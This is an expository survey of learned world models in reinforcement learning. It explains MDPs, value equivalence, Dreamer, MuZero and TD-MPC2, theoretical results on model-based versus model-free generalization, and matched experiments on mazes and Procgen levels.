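# Generalization of Learned World Models and Model-Based Agents

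## What is a learned world model, and what counts as generalization?

A learned world model, usually a neural network, predicts what comes next in an environment, often including the reward, given the current state or observation and an action. Agents use such models to plan, or to practise on predicted experience instead of real experience. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. They credit a later paper by David Ha and Schmidhuber with making the idea influential in modern deep learning.

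The term has since spread to video generators and other large simulators. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that even an ordinary action policy can be viewed as containing an implicit model of its world. The narrower sense used in reinforcement learning is more useful for asking whether a model helps an agent outside its training conditions, because it separates agents with an explicit predictor from those without one.

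### A robot on a four-by-four grid

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. Its standard description of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s, a), a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less.

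In one example, a robot moves on a four-by-four grid of cells. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are one step north, south, east or west. It starts in the southwest corner. The cell diagonally adjacent to the start is a wall, and a step into the wall or off the edge leaves the robot where it was. Entering the charging dock in the northeast corner gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps give a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Apart from the dock, the robot can occupy 14 cells, so it has 56 state-action pairs to learn about.

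A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function of a policy, v_π(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from state s if it follows that policy. Under the best policy a cell next to the dock is worth 1, a cell two steps away 0.9, and the start, six steps away, 0.9⁵ or about 0.59. These numbers obey a recursion called the Bellman equation:

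v_π(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v_π(S′) ]

The value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. An agent that knew the reward function r and the transition probabilities p could start from any guess at the values, repeatedly update them using this relation, and converge on the true values.

Learning agents usually know neither function. A model-free agent estimates values, or a policy, directly from experience. On the grid, it might store 56 numbers, each an estimate of the return that follows a particular step from a particular cell. A model-based agent learns approximations of r and p and computes with those. Its table also has 56 entries, but each one records where the step leads and the resulting reward. When the input is a camera image, neural networks replace the tables, and the agent may have to infer its position from past observations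 and actions, in which case the problem is a partially observable MDP.

### What an agent can do with a model

One use is training in imagination. The agent generates rollouts from the model, in which each predicted state becomes the next input, and improves its policy on them as if they were real. The classic example is Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm (1991). *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the agent improves inside the model, acts in the real environment, and uses the resulting data to improve both model and policy. This training produces an ordinary policy, which does not look ahead when the agent acts. In an unfamiliar situation, the model can therefore help only through what the policy learned from it during training or through the state representation it supplies.

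In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to choose an action when it needs to act. In model predictive control (MPC), the agent searches for the sequence of actions, up to some horizon, that has the highest predicted return. It executes the first part of that sequence, usually a single action, and then plans again from the new observation. A common search procedure is the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences from a probability distribution, scores each with the model, refits the distribution to the best few, and repeats. For discrete choices such as chess moves, the usual alternative is tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its computation on the promising branches. Replanning corrects some prediction errors, but errors still compound along each imagined sequence.

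A model can also serve only as a training signal. The network learns to predict the consequences of actions, and this auxiliary loss shapes its internal features, but the agent never plans with the predictions. *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a search-free algorithm that uses a transition model to improve its state representation. Such agents fall between model-based and model-free. They also complicate comparisons, since an agent with a world model may perform better because of its features and gain little from the rollouts.

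### What a model can be asked to predict

The most literal models predict observations. SimPLe, an agent for Atari video games, predicts each frame from the previous four and trains its policy on the predicted video. Predicting pixels takes a lot of computation, however, and much of a frame is irrelevant to the task. Some video models are trained without action labels. Zhu points out that these models average over the behaviour in the footage, which limits their use for choosing between actions.

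Latent models with reconstruction predict in a compressed representation, the latent state, and train a decoder to rebuild the observation from it, which forces the latent state to keep information about the scene. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) tested how much their agent DreamerV2 depended on reconstruction by blocking the image-reconstruction signal from shaping the latent state. Performance fell on 51 of 55 Atari games. Blocking the reward signal instead lowered performance on 22 games and raised it on 15. But the agent did poorly on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss gave the ball too little weight because it occupies a single pixel.

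Latent models without reconstruction have no decoder. A joint-embedding predictive model learns to predict the encoding of the next observation, and its loss compares the predicted encoding with the actual one. *MuDreamer* (2024) takes a similar approach, building on the Dreamer agent. Such models can collapse, meaning that the encoder maps every observation to the same constant. Prediction is then perfect but useless, so designers have to add something that keeps the encodings apart. Zhu cites LeWorldModel, which pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, one with equal spread in every direction.

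Value equivalence is a narrower target. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions on states, if the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is the same under both models for every policy and function in those sets. On the grid, the cell two steps south of the dock and the cell two steps west of it are both worth 0.9. A model that does not distinguish them makes no error in the value of the best policy, and it can be simpler than an accurate model. But if the reward is in the southeast corner instead, one of those cells is worth 1 and the other about 0.66, so the same model gets values wrong.

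Adding policies and functions to the two sets shrinks the class of acceptable models. Grimm and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the rewards are known, only the true transition function remains acceptable once the sets contain as many independent policies as actions and as many independent functions as states. For the robot, that means four policies and fifteen functions, counting the dock as a state. Value equivalence is therefore a matter of degree, and how well such a model generalizes to a new task depends on which policies and functions it was trained to be accurate for.

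### Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC2

Dreamer is one of three agents that recur throughout the literature. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its current form, DreamerV3. The world model encodes each observation into a latent state and predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues, while a decoder reconstructs the input. An actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value, learn entirely from the model's latent states. They train mostly on imagined rollouts that start from states in stored experience and have a prediction horizon of 16 steps. The critic accounts for rewards beyond that horizon. In the real environment, Dreamer samples actions from the actor without lookahead. DreamerV2, an earlier version, learned each Atari game from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the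 number of real inputs.

MuZero is a value-equivalent design. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, train it to predict the reward, value and policy for five hypothetical steps ahead. Its hidden state need not resemble the real state or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. At each turn the agent runs a tree search inside the model, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari, and uses the result to choose its move. The search also supplies improved targets for training the policy and value predictions. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the true rules. In Atari, extra search at test time helped only a little, and the policy network played well with almost no search. A high Atari score is therefore weak evidence that MuZero played well because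 it planned at test time.

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) controls simulated robots with continuous actions. It has no decoder. Its loss combines a joint-embedding term, which compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the actual next observation, with terms for reward and value, so it falls between the joint-embedding and value-equivalent families. It chooses actions by MPC. The planner samples action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, adds some proposals from a learned policy, and scores them all by predicted reward plus a value estimate at the end of the horizon. It then moves the distribution towards a weighted average of the samples and repeats the process. This procedure, called model predictive path integral control, is closely related to the cross-entropy method. The agent executes one action and then plans again.

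### What can change between training and test

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of related tasks by adding a context to the MDP, such as the random seed that generates a game level. The context can change the starting state, the observations, the transitions or the reward. It stays fixed within an episode, and training and test use different sets of contexts. *AnyGoal* (2026) isolates another case, in which the environment stays the same but the agent must combine familiar states and actions in ways that are rare in its training data.

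| Shift | What changes | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Layout transfer | The level, under the same rules and goal | The wall and the starting cell move |
| Reward transfer | The reward function | The dock pays nothing; a shelf in the southeast corner pays 1 |
| Changed appearance | How states look to the agent | The floor has a new colour |
| Dynamics shift | The physics or rules | The floor is wet and each step slides two cells |
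| New behaviour | Which actions the agent takes in which states | All training routes left the start eastward; the robot now goes north |

In the last row, the robot has seen the starting cell and has moved north from other cells, but it has never moved north from the starting cell. *AnyGoal* reports a failure of this type, in which a world model trained on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, performed poorly on the companion task Avoid-T, even though Avoid-T needed only familiar two-dimensional navigation.

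The boundaries between these shifts depend partly on what the model receives as input. If the robot's model is a table indexed by cell, moving the wall makes some entries false, so a new layout is also a change in dynamics. If the model instead receives a map and has learned that steps into walls fail, what it learned still holds after the wall moves. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) measures the effect of altering a room by dividing the model's prediction error in the altered room by its error in the original. A ratio near 1 means that the model predicts about as well in the new room as in the old. A large ratio is harder to interpret because rotating or stretching a room can give the model coordinates it has never received, which alone may cause it to fail.

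Researchers have studied some shifts more than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the state (including layouts), 29 the appearance, 20 the reward, and 19 the dynamics. Many vary several at once, but only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. The lack of reward-only environments is unfortunate for the study of world models, because a transition model should be easiest to reuse when the reward changes and the dynamics stay fixed.

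### Generalization, fine-tuning and sample efficiency

A zero-shot test allows no further training on the new situation. For example, in the standard protocol for Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels from the full range. A fine-tuning test allows further training and measures how quickly the agent recovers. The distinction is a little less clear for world models. A planner can take a new reward function and search for a new plan with no learning at all, whereas an agent of Dreamer's type would have to retrain its policy inside the model, which is still training even if it uses no new real experience.

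A common measure of zero-shot generalization is the gap between an agent's return on training contexts and its return on test contexts. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to the test score, because an agent that acts at random in both has a gap of zero. The error ratio for models has the same flaw, since a model that is equally bad in both rooms gets a perfect ratio of 1.

Sample efficiency, unlike generalization, is how much experience an agent needs to reach a given score on its training task. Much of the early case for model-based agents concerned sample efficiency or the final score on the training task. With 200 million frames per Atari game, a version of MuZero reached a median score of 731 per cent of human level, against 431 per cent for LASER, the best model-free agent in the comparison. This large advantage does not show how well the agent would handle unfamiliar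 games or altered rules. As Kirk and colleagues note, Atari and the MuJoCo robot simulations test a policy in exactly the environment where it trained.

Hafner and colleagues claim at the start of the DreamerV2 paper that world models facilitate generalization, but in their Atari experiments they trained a separate agent for each game and tested it on that same game. They also suggest that representations not tied to past rewards may generalize better to unseen situations, which these experiments could not test. The Minecraft experiments in the DreamerV3 paper come closer to testing generalization because every episode takes place in a newly generated world. However, the same generator produces all of these worlds, and Kirk and colleagues consider training on the full range of levels only a weak test of generalization.

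In this literature, "general" often describes the learning algorithm. DreamerV3 learns more than 150 tasks and TD-MPC2 learns 104, each with a single configuration of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers would otherwise tune for every task. Using a single configuration makes these methods easier to apply to a new problem, but it doesn't show how an agent trained on one problem will perform on another.

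## Why might a model of the dynamics generalize better than a policy or value function?

A model-free agent that stores its experience already has a kind of model. Many such agents keep past transitions (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, a technique Long-Ji Lin introduced in 1992. The buffer records these transitions exactly, so a learned model can at best match it on what the agent has already seen. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) points out that replay also allows a form of planning, because the agent can improve by doing more computation on stored experience, without collecting new data. The replay-based agent in that paper was more data-efficient than earlier agents with learned models.

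A learned model can predict transitions that are not in the replay buffer, but a value network can also estimate values for states outside its training data, so it is not obvious why the model's predictions should be more useful.

In some settings, a learned model has no advantage over learning directly from the data. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) describes two. In the first, the model is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so it contains nothing that is not already in the replay buffer of past experience. If a grid robot has never stepped north from its starting cell, the entry for that move is blank. The second is the evaluation of a fixed policy when the model and the value function are both linear in the same features. Temporal-difference learning moves each state's value towards the reward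 plus the value of the next state. Applied directly to the data, it reaches the same value function as fitting the best linear model and computing values inside it.

### What the data can rule out

Young and colleagues prove a theorem about action-values that applies between these cases, when the dynamics have some structure. The optimal action-value q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

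Suppose that a learner knows the reward function r and knows that the true transition function p belongs to some class H. Each member of H has its own optimal action-value function, and H_Q is the set of all of these. Given a dataset D of observed transitions (s, a, s′), the learner can discard candidates in two ways:

- H_B(D) contains the functions in H_Q that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max q(s′, a′), on every transition in D, where the maximum is over the next action a′. Q-learning, the standard model-free method for learning action-values, does something close to this when it runs to convergence on a fixed dataset.
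- H_M(D) contains the functions in H_Q that are optimal for some transition function in H that agrees with every transition in D. A learner gets this set by discarding models first and computing values afterwards.

By the theorem, H_M(D) is always contained in H_B(D), and it is strictly smaller for some classes and datasets. The two sets are equal if H is tabular, meaning that it includes every possible mapping from state-action pairs to next states.

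The containment holds because if q is optimal for a transition function p, it satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere under p. If p also agrees with the data D, then p(s, a) is exactly the observed s′, so q satisfies the equation on D too. The reverse can fail, because q may satisfy the Bellman equation on D but be optimal only for dynamics that contradict D. In the tabular case, one can repair those dynamics by replacing the contradicted entries with the observed next states. In a structured class, changing one entry changes others, and the repaired function may not belong to the class.

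Young and colleagues give a small example in which the state consists of a countdown (2, 1, 0) and two bits. The episode ends after the countdown reaches 0, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if both bits are then 1. The learner knows how the countdown works and that neither bit influences the other, but not what the three actions do to the bits. The data contain six transitions, one for each action from (2, 0, 0) and from (2, 1, 1), which together show the effect of every action on every value of each bit. Action 0 flips the first bit, action 1 flips the second, and action 2 changes neither. Only one transition function fits both the data and what the learner already knows, so H_M(D) contains only the true optimal values. Taking action 0 in (2, 0, 0) is worth 1, since the agent can flip the other bit next.

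One function assigns 1 to states where the countdown is 0 and both bits are 1, and 0 to all other states. It passes the Bellman test because all six transitions go from countdown 2 to countdown 1, and the function is 0 at both ends. It also belongs to H_Q, because it would be correct in a world where every action reset both bits to 0. The six transitions are inconsistent with that world, but the Bellman equation compares only the values at the two ends of a transition, so Q-learning does not rule out the function.

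The theorem makes strong assumptions. The environment must be deterministic, with finitely many states and actions, a known reward function, and episodes that always end. The true dynamics must lie in H, and both learners must start with the same prior knowledge. Young and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks satisfy none of these assumptions exactly, since their prior knowledge is implicit in the architecture. They also note that a learner who already knew the true value function could only do worse by learning a model.

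Young and colleagues infer that the models learned by value-equivalent agents such as MuZero may miss the information that makes H_M(D) smaller. They cite evidence that extra training signals improve MuZero's sample efficiency.

### A three-by-three maze

Young and colleagues used a nine-cell maze to test whether ordinary networks behave this way. The goal was in the top left corner, and each step gave a reward of −1. The observation consisted of the agent's position, the goal's position and the wall locations. Every training set included every transition from the eight single-wall mazes. The test mazes had two walls, and the training sets differed in how much of these two-wall mazes they covered.

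The researchers compared three agents that each learned action-values with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. One learned directly from the dataset. The other two learned from the predictions of a plain feedforward model, one using one-step rollouts and the other ten-step rollouts, both starting from states in the dataset. All three received the same number of transitions per update. An agent failed if most of its 30 independent runs preferred a wrong action in at least one cell of a test maze.

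| Training data from the two-wall mazes | DQN on the data | One-step model | Ten-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transitions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only steps along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Only steps from the cell farthest from the goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Young and colleagues predicted this pattern. In one of the two-wall mazes, the way out of the bottom middle cell is to the right, but in every single-wall maze, moving right from that cell is worse than moving up. With data only from the path, DQN has no examples of moving up from that cell in the new maze, so it still ranks up above right. The dynamics are easier to learn because where a step leads depends only on the agent's position and whether the target cell contains a wall, and the single-wall mazes are enough to learn this completely. The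 network had no built-in knowledge of this structure, but it predicted the agent's position in the two-wall mazes almost perfectly. One-step rollouts can therefore supply the outcomes of untried actions along the path, while ten-step rollouts can start in the far cell and explore the rest of the maze.

The last row tests layout transfer itself, and there the model did not help. Training in imagination improves the policy only in states that the rollouts reach, and rollouts from single-wall mazes never reach a two-wall maze. Young and colleagues expect decision-time planning to help here, because an agent placed in the new maze could plan from there, but they did not test this.

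### Mazes, buttons and pipes

The same team ran larger tests in which the agents collected their own data. The tests used three environments, each with simple local rules and an enormous number of states. ProcMaze generates a new maze for each episode. In ButtonGrid, the agent walks on a five-by-five grid, toggles buttons by stepping on them, and earns a reward when all are on. PanFlute has n pipes and n actions. Each action lights the bottom cell of one pipe, and the light climbs one cell per step. The agent earns a reward only when all the pipe ends are lit at once, which requires the n actions in one particular order. With nine pipes, a random sequence of nine actions succeeds about once in 387 million attempts.

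All the agents used DQN and differed only in the source of their training transitions: a replay buffer, the simple feedforward model, one of two latent models inspired by Dreamer, or a perfect simulator. With a million steps of experience, the simple model and the latent model with categorical variables both beat replay in the harder versions of ProcMaze and ButtonGrid. With 100,000 steps, the simple model's lead grew, while the categorical model did much worse. The latent model with Gaussian variables performed poorly in both environments.

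On PanFlute, some learned models outperformed the perfect simulator, partly because of an error in their reward predictions. They predicted a small reward when only some of the pipe ends were lit, and Young and colleagues show that this guided the agent toward the full reward. The environments also contained rare random jumps into rewarding states, which gave the agents examples of reward to learn from. Removing the jumps generally hurt the model-based agent, and on PanFlute with a million steps, it then did worse than replay.

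Young and colleagues included one environment, OpenGrid, where they expected the model to be useless. It is an empty grid in which the agent sees only an arbitrary code for its current cell, so the model has to memorize every transition. The simple model fell further behind replay as the grid grew. All of these tests used the same generator for training and evaluation, so the model's advantage is in sample efficiency, not in transfer to a different distribution of levels.

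### An exponential gap

The theorem of Young and colleagues simplifies an earlier one from *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), which reached a more dramatic conclusion. That paper defines a model-free algorithm as one that accesses a state only through the outputs of a given set of candidate value functions or policies. Such an algorithm can't distinguish two states if every candidate gives the same outputs for both, even if the states provide different information about the dynamics.

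Sun and colleagues construct a family of environments with a horizon of H steps and a shared reward function. With high probability, a model-based algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for any of them in a number of episodes polynomial in H. A model-free algorithm needs a number that grows like 2^H, which is just over a billion when H is 30. If it uses far fewer, there is some environment in the family where it has at least a one-in-three chance of returning a policy that falls short of the optimum by more than half of the maximum possible reward.

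The environments are factored MDPs, in which the state is a list of variables and the next value of each depends on only a few of the current ones. This construction has H variables with four possible values each, and the next value of each depends on just one current variable. With ten variables, the transition function has 160 parameters for each action and time step. If each variable could depend on all ten, the function would have about 42 million.

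Sun and colleagues stress that their model-based learner must start with a class of models that contains the true dynamics. This can be a much stronger requirement than having a class of value functions that contains the true values. They also show that a richer set of candidate value functions can reveal the hidden differences between states and remove the gap. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) objects that practical value networks are far more flexible than the set in the theorem, and that the failure depends on a reward designed to be sparse. In the tabular setting, the best known guarantees for the two kinds of method differ only by a factor that depends on the horizon.

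### Are dynamics simpler functions?

The dynamics may also be simpler than the policy or value function. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody can write down the best move in every position. When the dynamics are simpler, a learner can search a smaller class of candidate functions, which generally takes less data to narrow down.

Dong and colleagues give an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles the number and drops the whole part, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter under the discount factor γ. Apart from carries, this flips digit H of the result. The reward is approximately the first digit, so the best policy is to choose action 1 whenever digit H + 1 is 0, which makes the digits that later reach the front ones.

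The dynamics for each action are piecewise linear, with at most three pieces. The optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 when γ is 0.9. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces must grow exponentially with H for any policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the optimal reward, so a network of fixed depth would need exponential width to represent it.

This favours decision-time planning in particular, because an agent that trains in imagination still has to fit the complicated policy into a network. Dong and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated environment whose best policy had 765 pieces. DQN with 16,384 hidden units did not find a near-optimal policy in a million episodes, and two agents that trained their policies with a learned model did not find one either. Adding a three-step search through learned dynamics to DQN's value estimates brought it close to the optimum.

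It is unclear how often such environments occur in practice. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-dimensional environments whose dynamics had at most four pieces, and in 8.6 per cent of them the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a second generator, designed to produce more fluctuation, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7 per cent of cases. But they found no realistic environment in which a sufficiently large network could not represent a good value function. On several robot benchmarks, planning sped up learning but gave no further benefit once the model-free agent had trained to convergence.

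Later work replaced the count of linear pieces with circuit complexity, the size of the logic circuit needed to compute a function. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) starts with an example in which the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two bits, and the agent is rewarded when all are 0. The dynamics are trivial to compute, but the value function is not. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward from 1010 but never from 1011. Determining whether a state has any value therefore requires computing parity, and a classic theorem shows that circuits of fixed depth need exponential size to do that. The paper proves the same separation for a much broader class of environments.

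They also trained small networks to fit the transitions, rewards and optimal action-values of five simulated robots, and the action-values always had by far the largest error. This is weaker support than it looks, partly because their measure divides the squared error by the squared size of the predicted quantity. A robot's state changes little in one time step, so a model that merely copied its input could score quite well. The "optimal" values were also only estimates from a trained agent.

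*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) adds the policy to the comparison. Feng and Zhong build environments around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. The model of these environments is simple, but representing the best policy or its value is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In a second class of environments, the best policy is as simple as the model and only the value function is hard to represent. Feng and Zhong propose a hierarchy in which models are the easiest to represent, then policies, then value functions. Their results show only that such environments can be constructed, and the second class shows that a simple model need not give a planner any advantage over a learned policy.

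### When the policy is simpler

A policy can also be simpler than a model of the dynamics. Dong and colleagues note that part of the state may be arbitrarily hard to predict while the reward depends only on the rest. Suppose the grid robot from the previous section has a camera, and its room has a window onto a busy street. A model of the camera image has to predict traffic, even though the best policy is still a short list of steps to the dock.

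A value-equivalent model could leave out details that don't affect the task, but some complexity does affect it. For example, a robot might have to lift a pan of milk off the stove before it boils over. A good policy compares the height of the foam with a mark on the pan, while an accurate model has to predict how bubbles form, merge and burst. A rough model of the foam's average rise would probably be good enough for planning, but a designer who can choose the right rough model has already solved most of the problem.

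Learning more than the task requires also does more harm when the model is wrong. Young and colleagues compare this to a 2001 study of classifiers by Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan. In that study, modelling the whole data distribution tended to work better with little data, but learning only to classify tended to work better with plenty, at least when the modelling assumptions were false.

It would be a mistake, though, to judge simplicity by counting parameters. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a standard control problem in which the state x has n dimensions, the control input u has d, and the dynamics are linear with random noise w:

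x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t

The cost is quadratic in the state x and the input u. The policies have the form u = Kx, so a policy consists of nd numbers, while the model (A and B) consists of n² + nd. The model-based method still learns faster, even though the model has more parameters than the policy.

Tu and Recht first compare ways to evaluate a fixed policy. For one family of systems, the squared error of the model-based estimate is smaller than that of least-squares temporal-difference learning by a factor of about n. They then compare ways to find a good policy from N trials of T steps. The excess cost of the model-based method shrinks in proportion to nd/N. Policy gradient, the model-free method, adjusts K directly in the direction that seems to lower the cost. Its excess cost is larger by a factor of about T²n² in the plainest version and Tn with a common correction for noise. With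 the best correction the factor is only d, though Tu and Recht gave that version exact information that it would normally have to estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap in this kind of problem mostly to the amount of feedback, since each transition gives a model learner a whole vector to predict and a value learner a single number.

The analysis gives little evidence about generalization to new situations, because the learner faces the same system and cost function throughout. The true dynamics and the model are both linear, which removes the usual risk that the model has the wrong form. The policy results also assume that control inputs carry no penalty and that the right input can cancel the state completely at every step. All the comparisons are between particular algorithms in the limit of large amounts of data. Tu and Recht prove that no method can beat the model-based one by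 more than a constant factor on their family of control problems, but this does not rule out a better model-free method that matches it.

### Local, factored and shared

Dynamics are easiest to generalize when each part of the next state depends on only a few things nearby. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pool table. While a ball is far from the others, its next position depends only on its own position and motion, so a model that has learned this from some arrangements of balls can apply it to new ones. The value of a shot, however, depends on collisions several seconds later, and therefore on where all the balls are. Local dependencies can spread in this way over many steps, but *MoCoDA* notes that they do not always do so, since some systems consist of parts that never interact.

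They also calculate how much data such structure can save. A learner that treats the state as a whole needs a number of samples proportional to |S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Suppose instead that the possible situations divide into m regions (balls apart, two balls touching, and so on), and that within each region the dynamics split into k separate mechanisms. The number then becomes proportional to

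m k² (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k)

With 100,000 states, 100 actions, four mechanisms and sixteen regions, this expression equals 64,000, compared with a trillion for the unstructured learner. There are ten million state-action pairs, so a model that reached the required accuracy with close to 64,000 samples would have to predict correctly for many pairs it had never seen. The calculation assumes that the learner knows which variables interact and that its data cover every combination of inputs to each mechanism. The model can then be relied on for new combinations of familiar parts, but not for unfamiliar parts. The number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of mechanisms, which offsets some of the reduction in samples.

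MoCoDA uses this structure to create unfamiliar states and actions, predicts their outcomes with the model, and trains an agent on the results. The agent solved a robot manipulation task that its original data did not cover, and on which standard methods for learning from fixed datasets failed. A learned model is not always necessary. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) created new experience by swapping the independent parts of recorded transitions, which also improved performance significantly. Much of the gain therefore comes from knowing which parts of the world interact. The learned model extends the method to cases where the mechanisms share some of their inputs, which swapping alone cannot handle.

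For a model to generalize better, the dynamics also have to stay the same across situations. A step into a wall fails in every maze, so experience from all mazes trains the same prediction, while the best route differs from maze to maze. The same holds for tasks that share dynamics but differ in reward. *World Action Planner* (2026) analyzes this case theoretically. A model can learn from the data of all tasks, while an agent that imitates experts can learn each task only from that task's expert. The analysis does not compare the model with model-free reinforcement learning, and imitation is usually more sample-efficient for a single task.

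A value function can also learn the shared dynamics if it is trained on enough different rewards. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that the action-values of an agent trained on a sufficiently rich set of rewards determine a unique and accurate world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for policies. Letcher and colleagues extracted such a model from an agent trained to control Reacher, a simulated arm, using only goals defined by position. Policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were close to optimal on goals defined by velocity.

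## Do model-based agents cope better with new levels and layouts?

In maze experiments by Young and colleagues, training in imagination did not help in mazes missing from the data. They expected an agent that plans from inside a new maze to do better. This is hard to test fairly, because published model-based and model-free agents usually also differ in their networks, how much data they use and how often they reuse it.

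A world model can also improve an agent's score on new levels through better features, planning during training, or search at test time. This search uses far more computation per move than a policy network does. Researchers have to add the three mechanisms one at a time to find out which matters.

### A matched comparison on Procgen

*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent built to be as similar to it as possible. The two agents share a codebase, a network architecture and a method of replaying stored experience. They differ in the training loss and in how they choose actions. MuZero runs a tree search, while the Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random moves.

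Each agent trained for 30 million frames on 500 levels of a Procgen game at the hard setting, then played levels from the full range without further training. The scores below are averages over all 16 games, scaled so that the benchmark's reference minimum is 0 and its reference maximum is 1.

| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning + model loss | 0.60 | 0.45 |
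| Q-learning + model loss + reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero + self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The increase from 0.36 to 0.45 isolates the effect of learning a model without using it to plan. The basic Q-learning network already predicts the reward and the value one step ahead. Anand and colleagues extended these predictions to five steps, as in MuZero, but the agent still didn't search, so the gain must come from the extra training signal and the features the network learns from it.

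Adding planning, both in choosing moves and in computing the training targets, raised performance on new levels from 0.45 to 0.50. On the training levels it added 0.12, more than twice as much. For the two agents with a reconstruction loss, planning added 0.09 on training levels and 0.03 on new ones. So in these games planning mainly made the agents better at levels they had already practised.

The remaining gains come from self-supervised losses, which train the network to predict more than rewards, values and policies. The reconstruction loss trains it to reproduce future frames, and the contrastive loss trains it to distinguish the encoding of the true future frame from those of other frames. The self-predictive loss is a joint-embedding loss that trains the network to predict an older copy's encodings of future frames. The contrastive loss raised MuZero's score by 0.13, and the self-predictive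 loss raised it by 0.14. With the contrastive loss, MuZero reached in 10 million frames the score that otherwise took 30 million.

Some of these gains may come from planning with a more accurate model rather than from better features, because a self-supervised loss can improve both. To look for evidence of this, Anand and colleagues trained a decoder to draw frames from MuZero's latent state, without letting the decoder influence the agent. In two of the games, Chaser and Climber, the plain MuZero model did not keep track of details such as the positions of the character and the enemies. Adding a reconstruction loss made the predictions more accurate. In Climber, the score on new levels also rose, from 0.42 to 0.76. In Chaser, the more accurate predictions apparently did not help, because the score stayed at 0.24, while Q-learning with a five-step model scored 0.68 and MuZero with either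 of the other losses scored 0.89.

Planning can also make an agent worse. In FruitBot, MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels, while plain Q-learning scored 0.69. Adding reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57. Anand and colleagues suspect that, without it, compounding errors in a poor model had misled the search.

Every agent scored below zero on new levels of Maze, the game closest to a pure test of layout transfer. MuZero scored 0.58 on the mazes it had trained on and −0.25 on new ones, which is below the reference minimum. The agents did almost as badly on Heist, which hides a gem behind locked doors in a maze. An agent can therefore have a high average score on Procgen and still fail completely to find its way through an unfamiliar maze.

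Anand and colleagues also compared their agents with published model-free methods trained for 200 million frames. On new levels, PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, had scored 0.22. Prioritized level replay (PLR), which chooses the training levels the agent can learn most from, had scored 0.35, and PLR combined with automatic image augmentation had scored 0.49. MuZero scored 0.50 with only 30 million frames. A good part of its lead comes from its network and its use of replay rather than its world model, because the matched Q-learning agent scored 0.36 with the same amount of data, about the same as PLR.

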